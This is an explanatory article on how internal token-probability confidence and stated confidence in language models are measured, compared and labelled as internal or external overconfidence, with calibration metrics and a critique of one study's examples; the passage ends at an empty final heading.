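# Internal and external overconfidence in language models: how they are defined and why they diverge

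## What do internal confidence and stated confidence mean?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Internal confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer to a question. Stated confidence is the level of certainty expressed in the text it writes, either as a number or in words.

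The probability a language model gives an answer can differ from the confidence it states. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 a multiple-choice question: "Where would you be concerned about finding a cavity?" GPT-4 picked option E, "teeth", with a probability of 0.69. When the researchers asked how certain it was of that answer, it chose "very certain", the top of their scale, which they score as 1.00. They call this pattern external overconfidence, and the reverse, a high probability with low stated confidence, internal overconfidence.

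### The probability of an answer

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

P(token i) = exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

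Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A token's probability therefore depends on how high its logit is relative to those of the other tokens.

Internal confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions. Kumar and colleagues list the options under letters and end the prompt with "Answer:", so that the model's choice is a single token. Because a letter can appear in more than one form ("B" or "b"), they take the highest probability among each option's forms. They then divide the chosen option's probability by the sum over all the options. The 0.69 for "teeth" is therefore a share among the five letters, and it leaves out any probability that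 GPT-4 gave to other tokens. If GPT-4 had put 0.60 on E, 0.27 on the other four letters together and 0.13 on everything else, the reported figure would still be 0.60/0.87, or 0.69. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compute the same kind of share by applying the softmax to the option tokens alone.

Using letters as answers also avoids the problem that one answer can be worded in several ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer. In free text, the model has to divide its probability between the two phrasings, whereas with letters it can assign all of that probability to one letter.

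When a model writes an answer of several tokens, it computes the probability of each token given the question and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65. The product shrinks with length even when every token is highly probable, and ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes several scores that correct for length. One simple correction is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.87 for the three-token answer and 0.9 for the ten-token one.

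No correction for length solves the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "10 cents" and 0.4 to "ten cents" looks undecided, though the two add up to 0.9 for the same price. These probabilities also depend on the text before the answer, called the scoring context, so rewording the prompt can change them.

### Ways of stating confidence

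The most direct way to get a stated confidence is to ask for a number. Zhang and colleagues have the model rate its answer from 0, no belief in it, to 10, full confidence, and divide by ten to compare the rating with a probability. Kumar and colleagues tried a scale of 1 to 100 but preferred words for their main experiments. They argue that models interpret numerical scales inconsistently, while human writing offers plenty of evidence that "fairly certain" is stronger than "moderately certain". Their scale has six steps:

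| Wording | Score |
|---|---|
| Very certain | 1.0 |
| Fairly certain | 0.8 |
| Moderately certain | 0.6 |
| Somewhat certain | 0.4 |
| Not certain | 0.2 |
| Very uncertain | 0.0 |

The researchers chose the even spacing as a convention. A person who claims to be very certain may not mean 100 percent, so the scoring rule may account for some of the 0.31 gap for "teeth".

When GPT-4 chose "very certain", its prompt contained the question, the options and the answer, but not the earlier probability of 0.69. The prompt attributed the answer to "a language model", which was meant to limit any bias GPT-4 had towards its own output. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes stated confidence as a string of output tokens. Those tokens have their own logits, so any link between the stated confidence and the earlier probability has to come from the model's computation.

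Ordinary prose also expresses confidence, even when no one asks how confident the writer is. For example, "it is certain that" expresses much more confidence than "there is a possibility that." Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, call this quality linguistic assertiveness and note that users can see it directly, while the internal probability stays hidden. Assertiveness is harder to score than a number because even careful readers differ somewhat over how confident a passage sounds. When fourteen coders rated 800 texts from five sources, individual coders' ratings correlated with the average rating at only about 0.7. The researchers then trained models to reproduce the ratings.

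### Three comparisons

Two signals and an answer key allow three comparisons, which the literature often runs together.

- **Internal against stated confidence.** This tests whether two signals from the same model agree. It needs no answer key: the gap for "teeth" is 0.31 whether or not "teeth" is correct.
- **Internal confidence against correctness.** This tests whether answers with a probability of 0.7 turn out right about 70% of the time.
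- **Stated confidence against correctness.** This tests whether answers that the model calls 90% certain turn out right about nine times in ten.

Strictly, "calibration" refers only to comparisons of confidence with correctness, but usage varies, sometimes within one paper. Ghafouri and colleagues first use "epistemic calibration" for the match between internal confidence and its wording, and later for the match between wording and actual reliability. Zhang and colleagues reserve "calibration" for comparisons with correctness, which avoids confusing it with agreement between internal and stated confidence. A model could assign a probability of 0.95 to each of its answers, state 95% confidence each time, and get half of them wrong. Its internal and stated confidence would agree perfectly, but both would be badly calibrated.

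### Measures of calibration and agreement

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration means that the proportion of correct predictions matches the confidence at every level of confidence.

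Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the departure from that ideal into one number. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is a bin, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, and n is the total number of answers. For example, ten answers might fall into two bins of five. In the first bin, each answer has a confidence of 0.9 and three are right, so the gap is 0.3. In the second, each has a confidence of 0.5 and two are right, so the gap is 0.1. The ECE is then 0.2. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of predictions in each.

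Confidence scores can have a low ECE without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. Liang and colleagues note that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy has an ECE of zero. For example, a model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and states 70% confidence every time is calibrated by this measure, even though its score is the same for the 30 errors as for the correct answers.

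AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Dividing every confidence by ten would make calibration much worse but would not change the AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence.

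For the comparison between the two signals, researchers often use correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation, the measure in *Confidence Under the Hood*, first replaces each value by its rank:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of answer i. If four answers have internal confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and stated confidences of 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 1.0, the middle two swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The short formula is exact only when no values tie. On a six-step scale ties are common, and the usual remedy is to give tied answers their average rank and take the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

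Correlation ignores a constant gap. The following invented model answers 400 questions, 100 in each row:

| Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 60% |

The two signals have a correlation of 1.0 on either measure, and they have the same AUROC because they rank the answers in the same order. But stated confidence is always 30 points too high, so its ECE is 0.30, while the ECE of internal confidence is zero. Either signal could be used to find the least certain answers and recheck them, but answers given with a stated confidence of 90% are wrong 40% of the time.

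Internal and stated confidence can also be close in value without being associated, that is, without tending to rise and fall together. If both always lie between 0.95 and 1.00, they never differ by more than 0.05, but changes in one from answer to answer may not predict changes in the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore report closeness in value and association separately.

### Other internal measures

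Token probability is poorly suited to long or free-form answers, but researchers have several alternatives. These are internal in the sense that they don't rely on the model's stated confidence, but each measures something different.

The simplest measure is agreement among repeated samples. The researcher asks the same question several times while the model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities. If seven answers out of ten match, the agreement is 0.7. This needs no access to logits, but according to *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), such methods work perfectly only when matching answers use identical wording.

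Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), groups sampled answers by meaning so that paraphrases count as the same answer. A common test puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy across groups, −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one meaning has all the probability, 0.33 if two meanings split it 0.9 to 0.1, and 1.61 if five meanings are equally likely. High entropy therefore means low confidence. A later version uses the frequency of each group when token probabilities are unavailable. Low entropy does not guarantee that the answer is correct, and Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer.

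Kadavath and colleagues devised P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when it judges its own answer. After the model answers a question, a second prompt repeats the question with the proposed answer and offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researchers then read the probability of A. Like stated confidence, P(True) requires asking the model about its answer, but the measure comes from the output distribution rather than the reply. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated, but adding examples improved calibration.

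A probe is a simple classifier or regression that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers before it outputs a token. Researchers train the probe on many questions to predict some quantity, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor called P(IK), short for "probability that I know". It is an extra output that predicts, before the model generates an answer, whether that answer will be correct. They sampled 30 answers per question to create the training labels. They also retrained the whole model along with the new output, whereas a plain probe leaves the model unchanged.

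### Base and instruction-tuned models

All these measures can mean different things in different kinds of model. A base model is trained only to predict text, so its token probabilities estimate how a passage is likely to continue. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and, often, to give replies that human raters prefer. Training on these preferences usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for outputs that score well. GPT-4, which gave the "teeth" answer, was trained this way. Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with base models, which limits how far their calibration results apply to chatbots.

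The way to collect stated confidence also depends on whether the model is instruction-tuned. An instruction-tuned model will usually give a rating if the prompt describes the format. A base model continues the text, so it might follow a question about certainty with another question. Zhang and colleagues therefore show base models two worked examples, each with an answer and a confidence score, before the actual question.

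## How are internal and external overconfidence defined?

The terms come from *Confidence Under the Hood*, the 2024 study behind the "teeth" example. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence rises and falls with its internal confidence, a property they call confidence-probability alignment. They measured alignment as a correlation across whole datasets, and sorted individual answers into four types by whether each kind of confidence was high or low. Internal and external overconfidence are the two types in which one is high and the other low.

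### How the study scores an answer

Each answer takes two prompts. The first contains the multiple-choice question and is used to calculate the internal confidence, which is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of the options. Only the most probable form of each letter counts. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to "B", 0.04 to "b", 0.20 to "A", 0.05 to "C", and the rest to tokens that are not options. Without the 0.04 for "b", the options add up to 0.85, so the internal confidence is 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. Adding the two forms of B would give 0.64/0.89, or 0.72. The researchers found such ambiguous forms in fewer than 3% of cases, so this choice rarely matters.

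Dividing by the total for the options can greatly change the measured calibration error. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the raw probability of the chosen label with its share among the valid labels for five small instruction-tuned models. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the choice between them changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the share. The two measures differ when a model puts much of its probability on words that might begin an explanation, because the label's raw probability is then low while its share among the valid labels may be close to 1.

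In reply to the second prompt, the model states its confidence on the six-step scale, from 1.0 ("very certain") to 0 ("very uncertain"). Because the prompt is worded in the third person, Kumar and colleagues interpret the reply as an estimate of whether the answer is correct. Internal confidence, by contrast, measures how strongly the model favours one letter as its next token.

### The four types

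| | High stated confidence | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High internal confidence** | Consistent alignment | Internal overconfidence |
| **Low internal confidence** | External overconfidence | Consistent discordance |

"Consistent discordance" is an odd name, because it covers answers for which both signals show low confidence. Kumar and colleagues interpret consistent alignment as a sign of clear comprehension and consistent discordance as a sign that the model is aware of its limits. They also suggest that external overconfidence may come from overlearned social norms. These explanations are conjectures, and the labels depend only on the two scores.

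### How closely the two signals matched

The researchers asked six models every question from five multiple-choice datasets. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, RiddleSense consists of riddles, and QASC, OpenBookQA and ARC mostly test school science. The models were GPT-4, three successive versions of GPT-3, and two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2. The table gives the lowest and highest Spearman correlation for each model.

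| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 (ARC) | 0.47 (QASC) |
| GPT-3 with instruction tuning and RLHF (text-davinci-003) | 0.25 (OpenBookQA, ARC) | 0.40 (CommonsenseQA, QASC) |
| GPT-3 with instruction tuning (text-davinci-002) | 0.13 (OpenBookQA) | 0.19 (RiddleSense) |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | −0.04 (ARC) | 0.01 (CommonsenseQA) |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 (CommonsenseQA) | 0.15 (ARC) |
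| Phi-2 | −0.05 (QASC) | 0.07 (ARC) |

Even the strongest of these correlations, 0.47, is moderate. It means that the ranking by internal confidence accounts for about 22% of the variance in the ranking by stated confidence. The results for Zephyr and Phi-2 are harder to interpret because both models sometimes failed to give a valid rating. Phi-2 once listed several ratings, and Zephyr sometimes repeated the answer options. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current chatbots.

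The paper gives the short formula for Spearman's correlation, which assumes no ties, but a scale of six ratings produces many. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has 12,247 questions, so each rating covers about 2,000 answers on average. If a model called every answer "very certain", all its stated ratings would share the average rank. With four answers, the internal ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 would each be compared with a rank of 2.5. The squared differences add up to 5, and the formula gives 1 − 30/60, or 0.5. The result is the same for any number of answers. The model would therefore score above GPT-4's best result, even though its ratings would carry no information about its internal confidence.

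Kumar and colleagues may well have used software that handles ties properly. The short formula raises correlations when there are many ties, so the near-zero results for text-davinci-001 would be surprising if they had used it.

The claim that every coefficient is significant at p < 0.01 is more clearly wrong. In a large sample, a correlation is significant at that level on the usual two-sided test only if its size exceeds about 2.58/√n, where n is the number of questions. For all 12,247 questions in CommonsenseQA, the threshold is 0.023. The paper reports a correlation of 0.01 for text-davinci-001 on this dataset, so the unrounded value is at most 0.015, which would need about 29,500 questions to be significant. Phi-2's correlation on RiddleSense is reported as 0.00, and even an unrounded value of 0.005 would need about 265,000 questions, more than twenty times the size of CommonsenseQA.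 The mistake does not affect the main finding, since GPT-4's correlation of 0.42 on CommonsenseQA is far above the threshold.

### Gaps in the definitions

Kumar and colleagues don't give a threshold for high confidence. Arrows beside their examples mark a stated confidence of 0.8 as high and 0.6 as low, and an internal confidence of 0.97 as high and 0.69 as low. This leaves no way to classify an answer with an internal confidence of 0.85. A model can also assign 69% of the probability to one of five options, more than three times the share expected by chance, and still count as having low confidence.

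In a separate analysis of right and wrong answers, the researchers split internal confidence at its median. Using the same split for the four types would provide a definite cut-off, but half of the answers would then count as low however probable they were. If the median were 0.99, an answer with a probability of 0.98 would count as low, and a model that called it "very certain" would be classed as externally overconfident.

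The two definitions also differ in form. The paper defines external overconfidence as stated confidence that "surpasses" internal confidence, whereas internal overconfidence requires one signal to be high and the other low. An answer with an internal confidence of 0.30 and a stated confidence of 0.60 therefore fits two categories. It is external overconfidence because the stated confidence is higher, but it is also consistent discordance because both numbers are low by the paper's own arrows. Internal confidence can also exceed stated confidence without counting as internal overconfidence. On one question, GPT-4 had an internal confidence of 0.60 and chose "very uncertain", which scores 0. The paper classifies this as consistent discordance, although the gap is almost twice as large as the 0.31 gap for "teeth".

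A worded scale and a probability also have no common unit, so the size of the gap between them depends partly on the scores that the researchers assigned to the phrases. The two scales cover different ranges as well. The most probable of five options must have a probability of at least 0.20, while stated confidence can fall to 0. If a model spread its probability evenly over the five options and called itself "very uncertain", it would be as unsure as both scales allow, but its internal confidence would be 0.20 higher than its stated confidence.

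One remedy is to correct for chance. Zhang and colleagues make accuracy comparable across tasks with different numbers of options by subtracting the chance level, which is 1/K for K options, and dividing by 1 − 1/K. The same correction would lower an internal confidence of 0.69 among five options to 0.61, and the gap for "teeth" would grow from 0.31 to 0.39.

### Overconfidence about right answers

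Overconfidence usually means being more confident than one's accuracy justifies. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) uses the word in this sense and measures how often strongly worded answers are wrong. On a multilingual version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 15% of such answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were wrong, as were 49% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

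Kumar and colleagues' terms "internal" and "external" overconfidence identify which confidence signal is higher, which may or may not be the one that is wrong. Neither term refers to correctness, so a model can be "internally overconfident" about a right answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with an internal confidence of 0.98 and a stated confidence of "not certain", and 98 of them are right. All 100 are cases of internal overconfidence, although the internal confidence is perfectly calibrated and the stated confidence is far too low. If the model instead called all 100 answers "very certain" with an internal confidence of 0.69, and all were right, they would be cases of external overconfidence even though the stated confidence was accurate and the internal confidence too low.

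Averages over a set of answers make the relation to ordinary overconfidence exact:

stated − accuracy = (stated − internal) + (internal − accuracy)

The left side is ordinary overconfidence in what the model states. The first term on the right is the mismatch between the two signals, and the second is ordinary overconfidence in the model's probabilities. For example, a model with an average stated confidence of 0.90, an average internal confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.75 overstates its accuracy by 0.15. The mismatch is 0.20, and the second term is −0.05 because the internal confidence is slightly too low. The mismatch alone does not determine whether the stated confidence is too high.

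Some researchers use "overconfidence" to describe another probability, that of the model's confidence rating. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports "overconfidence at the token probability level". When a model should have expressed uncertainty and had to use a number, it chose 5, meaning "certain", in 80% of cases, and most of its probability was on the token "5". A high probability for that token means that the model would give the same rating almost every time, but it doesn't show how probable the answer was.

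### A definition based on the signed gap

Subtracting one signal from the other avoids most of these ambiguities:

gap = stated confidence − internal confidence

The researcher chooses a margin m before looking at the results. A gap above m is external overconfidence, a gap below −m is internal overconfidence, and any gap in between counts as agreement. Both terms are then defined in the same way, and neither needs a cut-off for what counts as "high".

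The margin should reflect how coarse the scale is. On a scale with steps of 0.2, a model that always picked the nearest step could still be off by 0.1, so a smaller margin would count rounding as a mismatch. The following table applies a margin of 0.2, one full step, to five of GPT-4's answers from the study:

| Internal | Stated | Gap | Type in the study | Type by signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
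| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Consistent alignment | Agreement |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.79 | Internal overconfidence | Internal overconfidence |
| 0.69 | 1.00 | +0.31 | External overconfidence | External overconfidence |
| 0.69 | 0.40 | −0.29 | Consistent discordance | Internal overconfidence |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 | Consistent discordance | Internal overconfidence |

Two answers change type under the new definition. For both, GPT-4 stated much less confidence than its probability would suggest, but the original scheme does not show this because it counts 0.69 and 0.60 as low. A drawback of the new definition is that "internal overconfidence" no longer implies high internal confidence, so a researcher who cares about the level has to report it separately. The result also depends on the margin. With m at 0.30, the fourth answer would count as agreement, and "teeth" would still count as external overconfidence,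 but by only 0.01. Reporting the gaps themselves, or the counts at several margins, would show this dependence.

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, already use a signed gap of this kind. They asked models how far they agreed with twelve claims about health, on a seven-point scale, and how confident they were. Their measure of internal certainty is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the seven options. It equals 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all seven are equally likely. They call a positive gap overconfidence and a negative gap underconfidence, whereas Kumar and colleagues call the negative case internal overconfidence. "Underconfidence" implies that the stated confidence is too low, and "internal overconfidence" implies that the probability is too high, but the gap alone doesn't establish either.

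Entropy and the probability of the top answer can give very different gaps between stated and internal certainty. Suppose a model gives 0.69 to one of five options. The entropy-based certainty is 0.35 if the other four options share the rest equally, and 0.62 if one of them gets all of it. If the model's stated confidence is "very certain", scored as 1, the gap is 0.65 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. Using the top answer's probability instead, the gap is 0.31 in both cases.

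For longer answers, measured overconfidence also depends on how the token probabilities are combined. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) defines internal confidence as the mean probability of the answer's tokens. If an answer has ten tokens at 0.9 each, a stated confidence of 0.9 would match the mean but exceed the product by 0.55.

The sign of the gap between stated and internal confidence can depend on how internal confidence is measured. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They scored how decisive the wording of each step was and compared it with three internal measures. On competition mathematics, the wording of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 0.83, while the internal measures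 averaged 0.76 for hidden states, 0.91 for token probabilities and 0.73 for agreement among samples. The model therefore sounded slightly less confident than it was internally when measured by token probabilities, and slightly more confident when measured by the other two. A signed gap is meaningful only if the internal measure is named. That measure also has to run from 0 to 1, like the stated score. Semantic entropy doesn't, so Zhang and colleagues report only its correlation with stated confidence, not the distance between them.

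### Other names for the mismatch

Much of the literature discusses this mismatch under the heading of faithfulness. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare the decisiveness of an assertion with the model's "intrinsic confidence" in it. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion, judging only from how the model worded it. This puts wording on a probability scale, which the six-step scale does only by convention. For intrinsic confidence, the researchers sample 20 more answers and take the share that do not contradict the assertion. The score for a response is

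faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

with the average taken over its assertions. They distinguish two ways to fall short. "Lack of hedging" means sounding sure of something the model is unsure of, which corresponds to external overconfidence. "Unnecessary hedging" is the reverse and corresponds to internal overconfidence. The score itself does not separate them, because it uses the absolute difference. A fully decisive answer that 12 of 20 samples support scores 0.6, and so does an answer with a decisiveness of 0.6 that all 20 support.

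A model that always sounds certain can still earn a high average score if its samples usually agree. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence and weight the bins equally, which gives this model a score of about 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current models and takes 0.5 to mean that wording and confidence are independent. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes the baseline in similar terms. However, the measure rewards decisiveness that is close in value to confidence, even when the two are not associated. A model that gave every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 would differ from its intrinsic confidence by only 0.25 on average and would score 0.75, even though its wording never changed.

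Later work often calls the match "faithful calibration". That name risks confusion with calibration in the strict sense, though *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers* explicitly separates the two. The main vocabularies line up as follows:

| Source | Name for the match | Stated confidence higher | Internal confidence higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Confidence-probability alignment | External overconfidence | Internal overconfidence |
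| Yona and colleagues | Faithful response uncertainty | Lack of hedging | Unnecessary hedging |
| Qi and Lerman | Calibration gap near zero | Overconfidence | Underconfidence |

*MetaFaith* (2025) follows the same convention as Qi and Lerman but makes the comparison explicit by saying that a model's language can be over- or underconfident "relative to its intrinsic uncertainty". This wording does not imply that the answers are wrong, but it still treats the internal measure as the standard that language should meet. Zhang and colleagues do not make that assumption. They point out that token probabilities are often badly calibrated too, and they call a difference between the internal and verbal signals "cross-channel misalignment", without attributing it to either one.

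## What does each pattern look like in real answers?

Kumar and colleagues illustrate their four types with sixteen answers in four tables. Each table has one example of every type, so internal and external overconfidence get four examples each. The researchers picked the examples to fit the types, so the equal numbers don't indicate how often each pattern occurs.

The tables list the option the model chose, but not the options it rejected or the official answer. The verdicts below therefore rest on general knowledge and could differ from the official answer, especially where the question is oddly worded. For a single answer, the signal more useful to the reader is the higher one if the answer is right and the lower one if it is wrong.

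| Question | Answer | Internal | Stated | Right? | Better signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal overconfidence** | | | | | |
| Where you met your best friend since kindergarten | School | 0.99 | 0.20 | Probably | Internal |
| The body of water with the fewest living things | Glacier | 0.99 | 0.20 | Probably | Internal |
| Where using a boat takes no navigation skills | Garage | 0.99 | 0.20 | Probably | Internal |
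| What wolves use to warn other wolves | Discreet shouting | 0.98 | 0.00 | Probably not | Stated |
| **External overconfidence** | | | | | |
| Where a cavity would worry you | Teeth | 0.69 | 1.00 | Almost certainly | Stated |
| What professors primarily do | Teach courses | 0.66 | 1.00 | Probably | Stated |
| The danger when a gas spreads from an open container | Fumes | 0.66 | 1.00 | Probably | Stated |
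| Who forms protective plates over the fingertips | Keratin | 0.64 | 1.00 | Unclear | Unclear |

The less helpful signal is not necessarily a faulty one, because even a well-calibrated probability of 0.69 usually goes with a right answer.

### Low ratings for probable answers

"School" is a sensible answer, since people who have been best friends since kindergarten usually met there. GPT-4 gave it a probability of 0.99 but rated it "not certain". If the "you" in the question is taken literally, nobody can check the answer. That could explain the low rating, though GPT-4's reason for it is unknown.

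The "garage" answer came from text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 with instruction tuning and RLHF. A boat in a garage needs no navigation because it isn't going anywhere, so "garage" is a good solution to the puzzle, even though hardly anyone would describe storing a boat as using it.

"Discreet shouting" is a poor description of how wolves warn each other, which they do by barking, growling or howling. It could still be the official answer if the other options were even further from a howl. The probability of 0.98 would then predict the answer key well, even though the answer describes wolves poorly. GPT-4's rating is also slightly ambiguous, because it replied "E. Very uncertain" when E on the prompt's scale was "not certain" and F was "very uncertain". Kumar and colleagues scored the words, which gives 0.00, while the letter would give 0.20, but both are far below 0.98.

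Such cases may occur because a multiple-choice question forces the model to choose. The probabilities of the options must add up to 1, so they measure how much better one option is than the rest. Suppose the logit for "discreet shouting" is 6 higher than the logit for each of the other seven options. Since exp(6) is about 403, its probability is 403/(403 + 7), or 0.98. With the same gap in logits, the probability would be 0.98 whether all eight options were good or all eight were absurd. If they were all bad, a model could reasonably give one option a high probability and still rate that choice "very uncertain" when asked.

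On this reading, the two signals are consistent, because an option can be the best available and still be false. Kumar and colleagues did not test this idea. One test would be to add "none of these" to the options. If the idea is right, the probability of "discreet shouting" should fall sharply, while the probability of a plainly true answer should fall only a little.

The forced-choice reading fits "glacier" less well. The model wrote that glaciers usually contain very few plants and animals, but that "some of the other options could also have fewer". The second prompt listed the options again, so the model could have named a rival, but it did not. Its doubt was about how the options compare, which the letter probabilities also measure, and they had put 0.99 on "glacier", so the two signals seem to disagree about the same thing.

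However, the written reason may have little to do with the rating, and may only be a plausible justification for it. The model writes from left to right, and it wrote "Not certain" before giving the reason, so the text of the reason cannot have influenced the rating.

An answer that Kumar and colleagues classify as consistent discordance fits the forced-choice reading better. The question was how a blind person could tell which cat has long hair and which has short hair. The model chose "grab it", with an internal confidence of 0.61 and a stated confidence of 0.40. It wrote that grabbing the cat was the only physical way to find out, but not the most practical or safe option. If this reason explains the rating, the model marked the answer down for being bad advice, without preferring any of the alternatives. The 0.40 would then be partly a judgement of the answer's quality, not a 40% chance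 that it was correct.

### High ratings for less probable answers

The external cases mostly have sensible answers. For most people, a worrying cavity is a hole in a tooth. "Teach courses" is a fair description of what professors do, although some spend more time on research. "Fumes" is right, at least for a harmful gas. A reader who trusted "very certain" in these three cases would probably have been right.

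"Keratin" is harder to judge. The protective plates in the question are fingernails, which consist mainly of keratin, so GPT-4 identified the right substance. But the question begins with "Who", so the answer should be a person or an animal. If the official answer is something like "people", "keratin" is wrong and the probability of 0.64 is a better signal than "very certain". This is the only one of the four external cases in which "very certain" may have misled the reader.

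The lower probabilities may come from options that mean nearly the same thing. Answering with letters avoids the problem of multiple wordings only if the options differ in meaning. Suppose GPT-4 had put 0.69 on "teeth", 0.25 on "molar" and 0.06 on the other three options. The total for a cavity in a tooth would then be 0.94, and "very certain" would be a reasonable summary. The 0.69 would also be reasonable as the probability that the question's author intended "teeth" as the answer.

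The way CommonsenseQA was built makes such overlaps plausible. Its questions come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Crowd workers were given several concepts that have the same relation to a single source concept, and they wrote questions that distinguish between them. Talmor and colleagues give three example questions about a river. "Waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" are options in all three, and each is the right answer to one of them. A database at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists "molar" as one of ConceptNet's locations for cavities, so "molar" could have been an option beside "teeth", but the listing does not show that it was.

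QASC, the source of the "keratin" question, also contains near-duplicate answer options. One example, from a partial copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, is a question about why organisms use carbon, oxygen and hydrogen. Its eight options include "It helps them survive" and "survival". Both are wrong according to the answer key, which gives "to store energy", so here the overlap would split the probability of a wrong answer.

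A researcher could test the split-probability reading by removing one of the similar options. In the invented example, removing "molar" and leaving the other proportions unchanged would raise the probability of "teeth" from 0.69 to 0.92 (0.69/0.75). Removing an unrelated option with a probability of 0.02 would raise it only to 0.70.

The model's reason for "fumes" counts against this explanation. It wrote that fumes can be toxic and that the other options, which had received 0.34 of the probability, "do not present a danger in this situation". If one of them had meant nearly the same as "fumes", the model should have described it as dangerous too. This evidence is weak because, as with "glacier", the model gave its rating before its reason. Still, the model may have been less sure when it chose the letter than when it rated the finished answer.

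These examples also give little support to the idea that external overconfidence comes from overlearned social norms. Of the four external cases, only the question about professors comes close to a social practice. In their discussion, Kumar and colleagues describe a question about "common social practices", but the example in the accompanying table is about cavities. They also describe the example of internal overconfidence as a question about historical events, but none of the four internal cases concerns history.

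### Errors in the published examples

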